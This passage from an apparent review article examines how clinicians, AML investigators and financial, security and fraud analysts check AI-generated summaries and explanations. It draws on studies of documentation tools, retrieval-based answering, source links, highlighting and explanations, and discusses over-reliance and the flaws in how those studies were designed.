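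However, this clock did not count periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it could miss time a physician spent carefully reading the draft. Clinicians may also have chosen cases that suited the scribe, since they decided when to use it and used it for only 8.6% of notes.

### What clinicians say about their checking

Software logs of editing contain little information about reading, so researchers have also asked clinicians directly. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries and referral or discharge letters. The survey did not record which model versions they used.

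These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Of the 56 users, 36 (64.3%) had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. This figure doesn't measure the share of documents that contained such an error.

The real rate of verification could be lower than 70.3%, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are and few can remember what share of several months' documents they checked. "Line by line" can also mean rereading the draft without opening the patient's chart. But the other 29.7% may still have been read. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong and skim the rest.

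Users who trusted the tools more tended to say they checked less (ρ = −0.31, where −1 would mean the rankings by trust and by checking were exact opposites). The confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the link could be fairly strong or close to zero. Trust may lead people to check less, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so keep trusting the tool.

Users who had found an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because finding an error may have made users more careful, but careful users are also more likely to find errors.

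These users' average score for trust in the accuracy of AI output was 44.4 out of 100, and 73.2% were concerned about factual errors, about the same as among colleagues who used AI less often or not at all (77.1%). Concern about errors evidently did not stop these users from using AI every week, or lead them to check everything it wrote.

### How often clinicians open the source

Logs could replace some of this guesswork by recording when a clinician opens the chart or plays back the visit before signing. No study of a scribe or summary tool in daily use appears to have published such a log. Some hospitals should be able to get this data. For example, the Stanford tool linked every statement to the note it came from, according to epocrates.

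The closest available figures come from test cases. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians wrote summaries of complex patients using software that organised the chart and linked to the clinical notes. They opened 252 links in 87 chart reviews, or 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case, 2.0 for another and 0.9 for the third. If the number of links opened depends this much on the case, a hospital could not use it alone to judge how carefully a physician checks the notes, because a physician with simple patients would have less reason to open them.

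## Evidence from AML investigators and the analysts closest to them

No published study appears to have measured how many AML investigators catch errors planted in case summaries, or how often they open the transactions behind a summary. One experiment had AML staff work with and without a language model, but it scored their finished work, not the model's output. The nearest evidence on catching errors comes from people with similar jobs, such as security, financial and fraud analysts.

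### Faster work at a Georgian bank

Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 AML employees at a bank in Georgia in October and November 2025 for a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*. The employees used a chatbot built on an unnamed language model to review a contract in Slovak, prepare a company profile from a Russian document, search the news for signs of trouble at a company, and check the background of someone who wanted to open an account.

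The dissertation's abstract and methods chapter describe different designs. The abstract describes five tasks and two separate groups, one with AI and one without. The methods chapter describes a crossover in which everyone did four tasks, two with AI and two without. Half of the staff used AI for the contract and the news search, and the other half used it for the company profile and the background check.

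The study was almost certainly a crossover in which each participant did two tasks with AI and two without, and the abstract probably describes an earlier plan. The survey afterwards asked all the participants to compare their AI-assisted tasks with their manual ones, which makes sense only if everyone had done both. The number of results is consistent with either design, because 104 results with AI and 104 without could come from 52 people doing two tasks each way, or from two groups of 26, one doing all four tasks with AI and the other doing all four without.

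| Average per task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13.8 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| Corrections | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.23 | 3.20 |

The time saving is large enough to be credible despite most doubts about the method, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Bagashvili reports a p-value of 0.012, but the test treated the 104 pairs of results as independent even though each person contributed two. In the extreme case where a person's second pair added no new information, the p-value would be about 0.08.

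The dissertation's summary also reports a large gain in confidence, with an effect size of 0.70, but that number is the result for satisfaction. Staff said in the survey that they felt confident about their AI-assisted work, but they did not rate their confidence in their manual work for comparison.

None of these results measures over-reliance. Bagashvili scored the accuracy of the work staff handed in, by counting correct identifications and judging completeness, but did not record the chatbot's errors. The 84% average means that some of the work contained errors or gaps, which could be chatbot mistakes that staff accepted or mistakes that staff made themselves. At least some of the chatbot's output was apparently faulty, since one participant complained that AI tools sometimes lose context and take extra effort to correct.

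The count of corrections might have helped, but the dissertation defines it in two ways. In the methods chapter, it is the number of corrections a task needed after review, and later it is the number of changes participants made before submitting. The lower figure shows better work under the first definition, but under the second it could mean either that participants found less to fix or that they checked less.

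People who spent longer on an AI-assisted task tended to score higher on it (r = 0.44), while time and accuracy were only weakly related in manual work (r = 0.16). They may have used the extra time to check the chatbot's answers, which would suggest that checking helps. But the tasks also differed, and this could explain the correlation too, since a task involving a contract may take longer than a news search and also suit the chatbot better.

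The choice of tasks limits what the trial can show about summaries. An employee who doesn't read Slovak cannot check the chatbot's account of the contract against the original, however much time she has. She can only ask for another translation, so the human check is especially weak on a task where AI is especially useful. None of the four tasks involved judging an alert from a list of transactions, so the trial provides little evidence about whether staff would have noticed the tile importer's missing $48,000.

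### A drafting tool that checks its own work

If an investigator finds the transfer and the bank decides to report it, someone has to write the narrative. According to *Co-Investigator AI*, FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a suspicious activity report take 25 to 315 minutes.

The simplest way to automate this is to give a language model the case data and ask for a narrative. Co-Investigator AI's developers tried it with models including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. The developers give no counts, but they say that checking and correcting these drafts cancelled out the time saved.

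They therefore divided the work among several programs, which they call agents:

1. Software collects the transaction records, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals, and turns them into structured summaries. Another program masks sensitive details before any outside model sees them.
2. Statistical classifiers rank the crimes that the case might involve, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer.
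3. A planning agent chooses specialist agents to suit those crimes. One looks for unusual payment volumes, for example, and another for links to high-risk countries. A further agent searches news and sanctions lists.
4. A writing agent combines their findings into a draft.
5. A checking agent compares the amounts, dates and names in the draft with the case data, and compares the rest of the draft with the specialists' findings.
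6. An investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the changes in later versions.

This should catch many fabrications. If the writing agent changed $48,000 to $84,000, the checking agent could find the mismatch without human help.

The checking agent has more trouble with omissions, because it looks for specialists' findings that the draft has left out. If no specialist considers the payment to the used-car exporter unusual, the draft won't mention it and the checking agent will have nothing to flag. The first step could also lose information, since it condenses the records before any specialist sees them. An investigator who knows that software has already checked the draft may look less carefully for anything missing, though the developers did not test this.

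The developers asked six experienced investigators at a financial technology company to rate the drafts from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for the time they would save. The developers divided these scores by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time.

Nobody timed the investigators. The 61% time saving is an opinion rating of 3.06 out of 5, converted to a percentage. That rating is just above the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, and the same conversion would give a draft with the lowest possible rating a 20% time saving. The ratings for individual parts of the system are also opinions presented as measurements. The agent that looks for unusual locations averaged 5.00, which the paper presents as "perfect accuracy".

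These ratings come from a test by the tool's developers, who don't say how many drafts the six investigators read. The ratings cover the quality of the drafts, not how well the investigators reviewed them. The developers planted no errors and didn't check for mistakes the investigators missed.

### What analysts correct when they edit

Security analysts at Google do work that resembles the end of an AML investigation. They investigate break-ins, phishing and malware, then condense the record into a short summary for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested 18 of these analysts in the second half of 2024, using records of 50 real incidents and drafts by Gemini 1.5 Flash.

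In one experiment, analysts read the record of an incident and chose between the original human summary and an AI draft, labelled only A and B. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They complained of missing details in 35% of the AI drafts and inaccuracies in 42%. One draft gave the impression that security software had blocked some malware before any of it ran, but the first stage had run. Another included a claim, which nobody had recorded, that a project's owner was working to improve security.

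Missing details were most common in malware cases, at 62%. The human summaries also had gaps, and analysts often credited the AI draft with relevant detail. They criticised the facts in a human summary in only nine comparisons.

Kramer and colleagues then gave analysts 75 AI drafts to edit. The analysts reported correcting facts at least a little in 44 of them (59%) and adding details in 54 (72%). The median edit changed 27% of the text.

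These analysts were evidently comparing the drafts with the record. Their instructions helped by requiring them to read the record before editing, so they already knew what had happened. Two thirds of the 18 also had more than ten years of experience. An investigator who starts with the summary works in the opposite order, and Wang's shoppers gave a summary more than twice as much weight when they read it first.

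Reading the record first also left little time to save. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). They had to learn about each incident either way, which Kramer and colleagues suspect took most of the time.

That casts some doubt on larger savings elsewhere. A tool can save time on writing, which doesn't reduce accuracy if the draft is sound, or on reading, which removes part of the human check. Staff at the Georgian bank halved their time on tasks that consisted largely of reading, so they may have checked less, and the same may be true of the savings in Hong Kong's tests. A bank could find out where its savings come from by logging how long investigators spend in the transaction records before and after introducing the tool.

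Writing can be part of the investigation. One of the Google analysts valued it as a chance to step back and check that every lead had been followed and the whole story made sense. An investigator who writes a SAR narrative herself may discover that she cannot explain a payment, a problem she might miss if she were given a finished narrative.

Kramer and colleagues asked two other analysts to compare the edited drafts with the original human summaries, but did not count the errors that remained after editing. The two analysts preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17.

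The comparison gave the edited AI drafts an advantage, because analysts had written the originals during live investigations in 2022 and 2023, while the editors had quiet conditions and a list of what a good summary should contain. During the experiment, the analysts also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions as the editors. Comparing the edited drafts with these would have shown how much the AI contributed. Without that comparison, an unhurried second look at the incident could explain much of the preference for the edited drafts.

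Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey, seven preferred to start with a draft and five preferred to start from scratch. Those who disliked starting with a draft objected mainly to the effort of finding its factual errors.

### How many wrong answers survive a chance to check

A small experiment at the US Federal Reserve gives a rough idea of how many wrong answers analysts accept when checking is optional. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts questions about the policies and finances of large European banks, which had to be answered from long public documents. The AI tool searched these documents for the 20 most relevant passages and passed them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version), which wrote an answer.

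For each bank, the researchers randomly divided the questions in two. The analysts answered one half from the documents alone. For the other half, they had to record the AI's first answer without checking it. At least two weeks later, they returned to those questions and could send follow-up messages, open the documents, or do neither. An earlier research team had worked out the reference answers through several rounds of review.

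| Answers that matched the reference | Documents only | First AI answer | AI, free to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Low complexity | 66.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% |
| Medium complexity | 61.3% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| High complexity | 34.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The analysts did better with AI and a chance to check than they did alone. They were also much faster, at 1.2 minutes per question instead of 4.0. (The paper's claim of a tenfold gain when they simply copied the AI rests on an average of 0.3 minutes, which is impossible because the shortest time anyone recorded was half a minute. The three analysts' own averages suggest a gain of about seven times.)

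The table also allows an estimate of over-reliance, though Botti and colleagues did not make one. The AI's first answers were wrong 41.1% of the time. When the analysts were free to check, 34.1% of their answers were still wrong, so the net share of wrong answers they removed was

(41.1 − 34.1) ÷ 41.1 ≈ 17%

If they never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, they accepted about 83% of the AI's wrong answers. This rate of over-reliance would be lower if they did replace some right answers with wrong ones, because they must then also have corrected more of the AI's wrong answers.

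This is a rough estimate from three people. The improvement from 58.9% to 65.9% could be due to chance, and the AI may have given a different first answer when the analysts asked again. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with an earlier team's, sometimes on a matter of judgement. Accepting a wrong answer did not necessarily leave the analysts worse off, because they got 47% of the questions wrong when working alone.

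The analysts recorded opening the documents before settling on an answer for 24% of the simple questions, 38% of the medium ones and 39% of the hardest. They had some sense of where the AI was likely to fail, but it was too weak. On the hardest questions, 59% of the final answers were wrong. At least 20% of the final answers must therefore have been wrong without anyone opening a document, even if every check was on a question the analysts got wrong.

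The analysts' answers were not significantly more accurate when they had opened the documents. Botti and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the analysts opened them for harder questions. This is plausible, but analysts who open a document also may not find the right passage among thousands of pages.

| Answers that matched the reference | Documents only | First AI answer | AI, free to check |
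|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 48.6% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| Analyst B | 33.3% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Analyst C | 72.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Analyst C scored highest on a test of banking knowledge and lowest on a test of AI knowledge. C did better alone than with the AI, even when free to check. Analyst B, who knew the most about AI, had a poor score alone and more than doubled it with the AI. With roughly 50 answers per condition, C's six-point drop could easily be chance. But if the same tool helps weaker investigators, a bank that looks only at the average could miss a decline in performance among its best ones.

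### When analysts see a score

Fraud analysts have taken part in more careful experiments, but these predate workplace language models and involve a risk score instead of a summary. The experiments are useful mainly for showing how much a trial's design can change its conclusion.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional analysts who review payments for an online retailer. A statistical model automatically approves the safest payments and rejects the riskiest, and the analysts decide the uncertain ones. They first judged 200 payments using only the transaction data, and then 200 others with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged payments using the data, the score and an explanation listing the six factors that had influenced the score most, much like the red flags OCBC's system gives its analysts. Three different methods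 produced the explanations, for 300 payments each.

Adding the score cut the average decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so the analysts did about as well as they would have by guessing at random. Jesus and colleagues considered the fall (p = 0.08) significant, using a looser threshold than usual. Explanations raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

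A likely reason is that the score added little information about these payments. The analysts saw only cases in which the model was unsure, so the scores were all close together and could hardly separate fraud from honest purchases. Having a score may still have led the analysts to spend less time on the data. The order of the stages could also have contributed, since everyone first saw only the data and got the score later.

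Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue. This difference matters because the analysts approved most payments, which is sensible when fraud is uncommon. Jesus and colleagues report how often the analysts caught fraud and how often they blocked honest customers, which is enough to estimate the analysts' accuracy on the real queue, assuming both rates would stay the same.

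| | Accuracy measured, 50% fraud | Accuracy recalculated, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 72% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57% to 60% | 78% to 80% |
| Approving every payment | 50% | 85% |

Analysts are still least accurate with the score alone, but they are now slightly more accurate with explanations than with only the data. Approving every payment would be more accurate than the analysts in all three conditions, yet it would be a terrible policy. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when few cases are bad, and any trial of AML summaries would have the same problem.

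Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments. They kept fraud at its real rate of 15%, collected 500 decisions per condition, and let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. They also replaced accuracy with a measure based on money:

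percent dollar regret = 1 − (revenue realised ÷ revenue possible with perfect decisions)

By this measure, letting through a $2,000 fraud is far worse than letting through a $20 one, and blocking an honest customer also costs money because she may shop elsewhere. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations added anything useful. They describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the earlier study.

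They also included random and irrelevant explanations for comparison. The same comparison would be useful in AML trials, because if real and random red flags make investigators equally willing to accept an alert, the list is persuading them without informing them. A money-based measure would be harder to use in AML. A retailer eventually learns about most fraud when a cardholder disputes the charge, but a bank has no such signal for a wrongly closed case.

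### Where AML work may be more or less exposed than clinics

Nobody has compared over-reliance in the two fields, so any comparison is an inference from how each kind of work is organised.

The high share of false alerts probably makes over-reliance worse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alerts warrant a report, and that the summary omits the decisive fact in five of those 50. An investigator who handles ten alerts a day would then see one such summary about every four weeks. In nearly all her other cases, the innocent explanation is correct. When the tile importer's summary describes a seasonal business, the description matches what she already expects, so she has little reason to look further.

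Relying on a flawed summary should be most dangerous when it wrongly clears a customer. If the summary wrongly makes a customer look suspicious, the investigator has to explain the suspicion in writing and someone else has to agree before the bank files a report, so she is likely to go back to the transactions. The opposite may be true at OCBC, where most alerts are genuine.

Work targets could also discourage investigators from checking AI summaries. If a bank expects ten closed cases a day, an investigator who spends 40 minutes on one customer's transactions falls behind and usually sees no benefit from the check. Doctors are also short of time, but those who can check a note from memory need less time to do it. None of the experiments with analysts imposed a daily target, so participants may have checked more than they would at work.

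Feedback is also scarcer in AML than in most clinics, so investigators have less chance to learn which kinds of summary to distrust.

Documented review should have the opposite effect. A final decision maker considers the investigator's recommendation, whereas a clinician usually signs a note alone. The decision maker could catch a transfer missing from the summary, but only by opening the transactions, and a second review adds little if both people work from the same summary.

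Examiners may also deter banks from closing cases on a summary alone, but only if the examiners can tell afterwards that the investigator read nothing else. That is difficult when American banks do not have to document their decisions to close cases.

Investigators' job is to doubt what customers tell the bank, which may also help. But they may doubt the customer and not the summary. An investigator might question whether the tile business is genuine without asking whether the summary lists all of its payments.

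Software can also check AML summaries more easily than clinical notes, because a bank's transactions form a complete list with exact amounts and dates. It can compare every figure in a summary with that list, as Co-Investigator AI's checking agent does. It can also show which payments the summary leaves out. A recorded conversation between a doctor and a patient has no such list of facts. For a busy importer, though, a summary might leave out hundreds of payments, and the investigator would still have to notice the one to the used-car exporter.

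## Interface changes tested against over-reliance

Whether an investigator notices the payment to the used-car exporter depends partly on how the software presents the case. Some designs put parts of the source record beside the AI's text. Others add an explanation or a recommendation, or simplify a score. Researchers have tested all of these designs, but seldom with people reviewing summaries.

### Passages from the source, or an AI's explanation

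Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help for people checking AI answers. They recruited 162 American adults, who judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta.

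Participants clicked a button beside each answer to open the help. A third of them got the full article. Another third got the three paragraphs that a standard search method had matched to the wording of the answer. The rest got a short explanation from an AI. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but they had in fact used the same model and asked it to justify the answer. (It sometimes objected anyway, and they kept those replies.)

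| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are over-reliance and under-reliance, which follow from the rows above them. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, then

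over-reliance = ½ × (1 − (correct judgements − answers accepted) ÷ *e*)

For the group with explanations, this gives ½ × (1 − (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.30), or about 60%. The estimates assume exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. They agree in direction with the published tests, in which people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.08), because the people who read explanations accepted nearly all the right answers along with most of the wrong ones. With a more accurate AI, explanations would look like the best design by this measure. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment. About 95% of judgements would be correct with explanations, compared with 90% using the full article and 84% using passages. But people would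 accept 30 wrong answers with explanations, 13 with the full article and 10 with passages.

The passages create extra work that the timings leave out. In the same example, people would reject about 150 right answers, and somebody would have to look those up again. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants may have preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. That is safer than accepting it, but a busy hospital might not tolerate the extra work for long.

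Results also varied with the kind of answer. For simple facts such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with explanations. They also did better with it than with passages, but that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.08). This analysis was exploratory, but a case summary is closer to the second kind of answer than the first.

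Irons and colleagues dropped articles for which a participant had hardly opened the help, so their experiment measures how well people judge once they open it. It provides little evidence of how many would open it without being asked. The participants were not professionals, and a news article is far shorter than a patient's chart.

Retrieved passages are especially weak at revealing what a summary omits. The search looks for paragraphs that resemble the AI's answer, so for the tile importer it would bring up payments from building firms and to tile manufacturers. It would probably miss a transfer to a used-car exporter, because nothing in the summary resembles it. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier information-extraction study by Butcher and colleagues, in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

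A model could also give explanations both for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. The AML triage design by Torres and colleagues would give investigators something similar, because it separates the evidence for suspicion from the evidence against it.

### A link from each statement to the record

Source links let the reader click a citation beside a statement to open the passage it came from, without having to search for it. Duke University's health system built them into Scout, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT models to answer questions about a patient's record. For statements based on clinical notes, Scout also shows the relevant words on an "evidence card".

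In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff to fill in templates for ten patients each. One template, used to prepare for a kidney transplant meeting, asked for the cause of the kidney disease, the date dialysis started and the latest heart tests. Participants completed five patients' templates with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients, so the participants were in much the same position as an AML investigator.

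A senior physician who knew the cases scored the finished templates from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout.

| | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 | 32.8 | 24.1 |

Scout saved more than a third of the time, even counting the time spent waiting for the model. Templates completed with Scout scored 0.20 points higher for accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and 0.84 points higher for completeness (0.44 to 1.24), so the finished work was at least about as good.

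The trial does not show how much the links contributed, because it compared Scout as a whole with the record alone. Isolating the links' effect would have required a group that used Scout without them. Gao and colleagues asked participants to verify their work in Scout or in the record, but their main text does not report how many links participants opened.

The timing suggests that no participant opened every link. In a sample of five patients, Scout's output contained 187 separate claims, or about 37 per patient. If that is typical and checking a link takes ten seconds, checking every claim would take just over six minutes, which is about as long as participants spent on the entire task.

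They also rated their own performance 4.8 points out of 100 lower with Scout, even though the physicians' scores were no worse. Gao and colleagues think that finding the facts oneself may give a sense of familiarity that reviewing an AI's answer does not. The extra doubt could be useful if it leads people to open the links.

Source links should work well for catching fabrications. If the scribe's note on the woman with the sore knee had linked each line to the recording, the metformin line would have had no link, or one that opened a passage about something else. An omission leaves no sentence to link, so an investigator could open every citation in the tile importer's summary, find them all correct, and close the case with more confidence than before.

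A link can also lead to a genuine passage that is out of date. Reviewers checked all 187 claims in the five-patient sample and found six unsupported. Two were true but had no proper citation. The mistakes in the other four included outdated information that a more recent note contradicted. A clinician who followed a link to the older note would find that it matched the claim, and would have to check for newer notes to catch the mistake.

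The template may account for part of the gain in completeness, which seems to contradict the worry about omissions. A form with a box for the date dialysis started shows an empty box when the date is missing, whereas an ordinary summary can leave out the date without showing a gap. A bank could try the same thing by asking the model to list every payment that doesn't fit the customer's stated business, though the list would still depend on the model identifying those payments.

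### Flags on doubtful sentences

Few readers will open 37 links, so software could point out the sentences that most need checking. Gao and colleagues' monitoring data give an idea of how well this might work, although they did not show users the results. They had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each claim with the patient's chart. It flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, including all six that human reviewers considered unsupported.

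With flags, a reader would have had three or four claims to check per patient instead of 37. But only four of the 17 flags would have led her to something false. Of the rest, 11 marked claims that the chart supported, and two marked true claims with missing citations. Someone who finds nothing wrong behind three flags out of four may begin to ignore them, particularly if she doesn't know that this checker rarely misses an error. (With five patients, nobody else knows that yet either.)

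A simpler change is to state uncertainty in the text. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which an AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Users trusted the AI less and gave more accurate answers. In a summary, such phrases would have to mark particular sentences, because putting them before every line would amount to a general warning.

### Marking the source instead of summarising it

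Highlighting shows the reader the whole document and uses the model only to mark parts of it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared highlighting with summaries in an experiment on 206 American law students. Each student read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered detailed questions about them while the text stayed on the screen. The researchers collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and used a model that Thomson Reuters had built to write one-sentence summaries of complaints.

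The highlighting was a by-product of that model. Each word had a score for how much it had influenced the summary, and the screen shaded higher-scoring words in darker blue. Students saw the highlighting, the one-sentence summary, both or neither.

Students without AI took an average of 22.3 minutes for the three complaints, and those with only the highlighting took 15.7, or 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both appeared to be slower than those who had only the highlighting, but the evidence for that difference is weak (*p* < 0.1). In all four groups, between 85.4% and 87.7% of answers were correct, and students with highlighting were just as likely to scroll to the end of the document.

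This is a poor result for the summary, but the task did not suit it. For one complaint, the summary had the words "wrongfully attempted to collect a debt", while students had to identify the state where a company had an address for service. A single sentence could not answer many questions of that kind. A longer summary might have saved the students time, but also made over-reliance possible.

The students also worked only with good output, because Nielsen and colleagues chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish. Of the 100 available complaints, 58 met that standard. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the students would have missed if the model had shaded the wrong paragraphs. Nielsen and colleagues mention research outside law in which highlighting reduced the quality of people's work.

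An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), which Nielsen and colleagues also describe, comes closer to everyday review of summaries. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for correctness and style. When the influential words were shaded in the source, they took 83 seconds per complaint instead of 148. Shading source text that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The shading increased the reviewers' trust in the summaries. Both reviewers had to hand in acceptable work, but the researchers did not measure quality more finely, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers were faster because they found the evidence sooner or because they checked less of it.

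In an AML case, highlighting has an advantage over links and passages because it keeps the unmarked material on the investigator's screen. If software marked the important lines in the tile importer's transaction list but failed to mark the transfer to the used-car exporter, she might still notice the transfer without opening another file. However, she would have to go through the list.

### Facts without a recommendation

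A tool can also organise the facts and leave the conclusion to the person. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this on 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians who treat badly injured patients. Participants listened to spoken reports on 12 injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recordings averaged about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide.

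In three cases, participants had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as the report mentioned them. In the remaining six, the same display also gave the patient's estimated risk and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
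|---|---|---|
| Facts against no support | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Facts and recommendation against no support | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Facts and recommendation against facts | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants did significantly better than with no support only when the display included recommendations, and neither display changed how long they took to decide. It is doubtful that the recommendations, some of which were wrong, caused the improvement, because most participants settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were correct 64% of the time in cases where a recommendation would follow, compared with 55% in cases with facts alone, even though the two displays had offered the same kind of help up to that point.

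Some of that gap is due to sorting, because a participant who corrected an answer after seeing the recommendation no longer counts among the early ones. But only 16 of 408 answers changed from wrong to right this way, too few to explain the whole gap. Differences between the cases, or chance, probably account for some of the recommendations' apparent benefit in the table.

The timing of participants' answers also shows how easily over-reliance can be overstated. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the participant was still working on the case, and 34 of those decisions ended up wrong. In 26 of the 34, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so the recommendation can have caused at most eight of the mistakes, or 11% of the 71. Counting all 34 as over-reliance would give a rate of 48%. The recommendation may have discouraged some participants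 from reconsidering, but these counts can't show that.

Twelve clinicians ignored the advice and 18 took it into account, including an emergency physician who found even a wrong recommendation useful because "it forces me to stop and think". More participants preferred recommendations than preferred no support.

The planted errors were all in the recommendations. When a summary omits a payment, the error is in the facts that come before any recommendation, so a display without advice does not protect against it. Such a display could even do harm if readers assume that facts shown without a recommendation are neutral.

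### Explanations of a diagnosis

People often ask for AI that explains itself because they expect that a reader who knows its reasons can spot the bad ones. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with photographs of skin. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 images with and without AI, and the AI was wrong about two of the 12.

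Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

| Change in accuracy among the public | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Answer with heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
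| Answer with similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. They gave higher average accuracy than the plain answer because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, this advantage would last until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. A company that chose a design by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that misleads people most when the AI is wrong.

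The misleading explanations mostly contained nothing made up. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma and explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was a fair description of the mole, but a layperson has no way of judging how much it matters. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. An AI summary that describes a seasonal tile business could similarly persuade an investigator with true statements that don't settle the question.

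Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the disease. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the AI's answer alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that was not significant. The explanations brought the physicians' confidence more into line with whether they were right, but had the opposite effect on the public when the AI was wrong.

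Xu and colleagues report that wrong AI output did not lower physicians' diagnostic accuracy. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who copied a wrong suggestion would usually have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Counting how often physicians adopted the wrong suggestion would better test their resistance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more cautious, reporting that the effect of wrong output fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. Both groups did worse with a wrong suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement.

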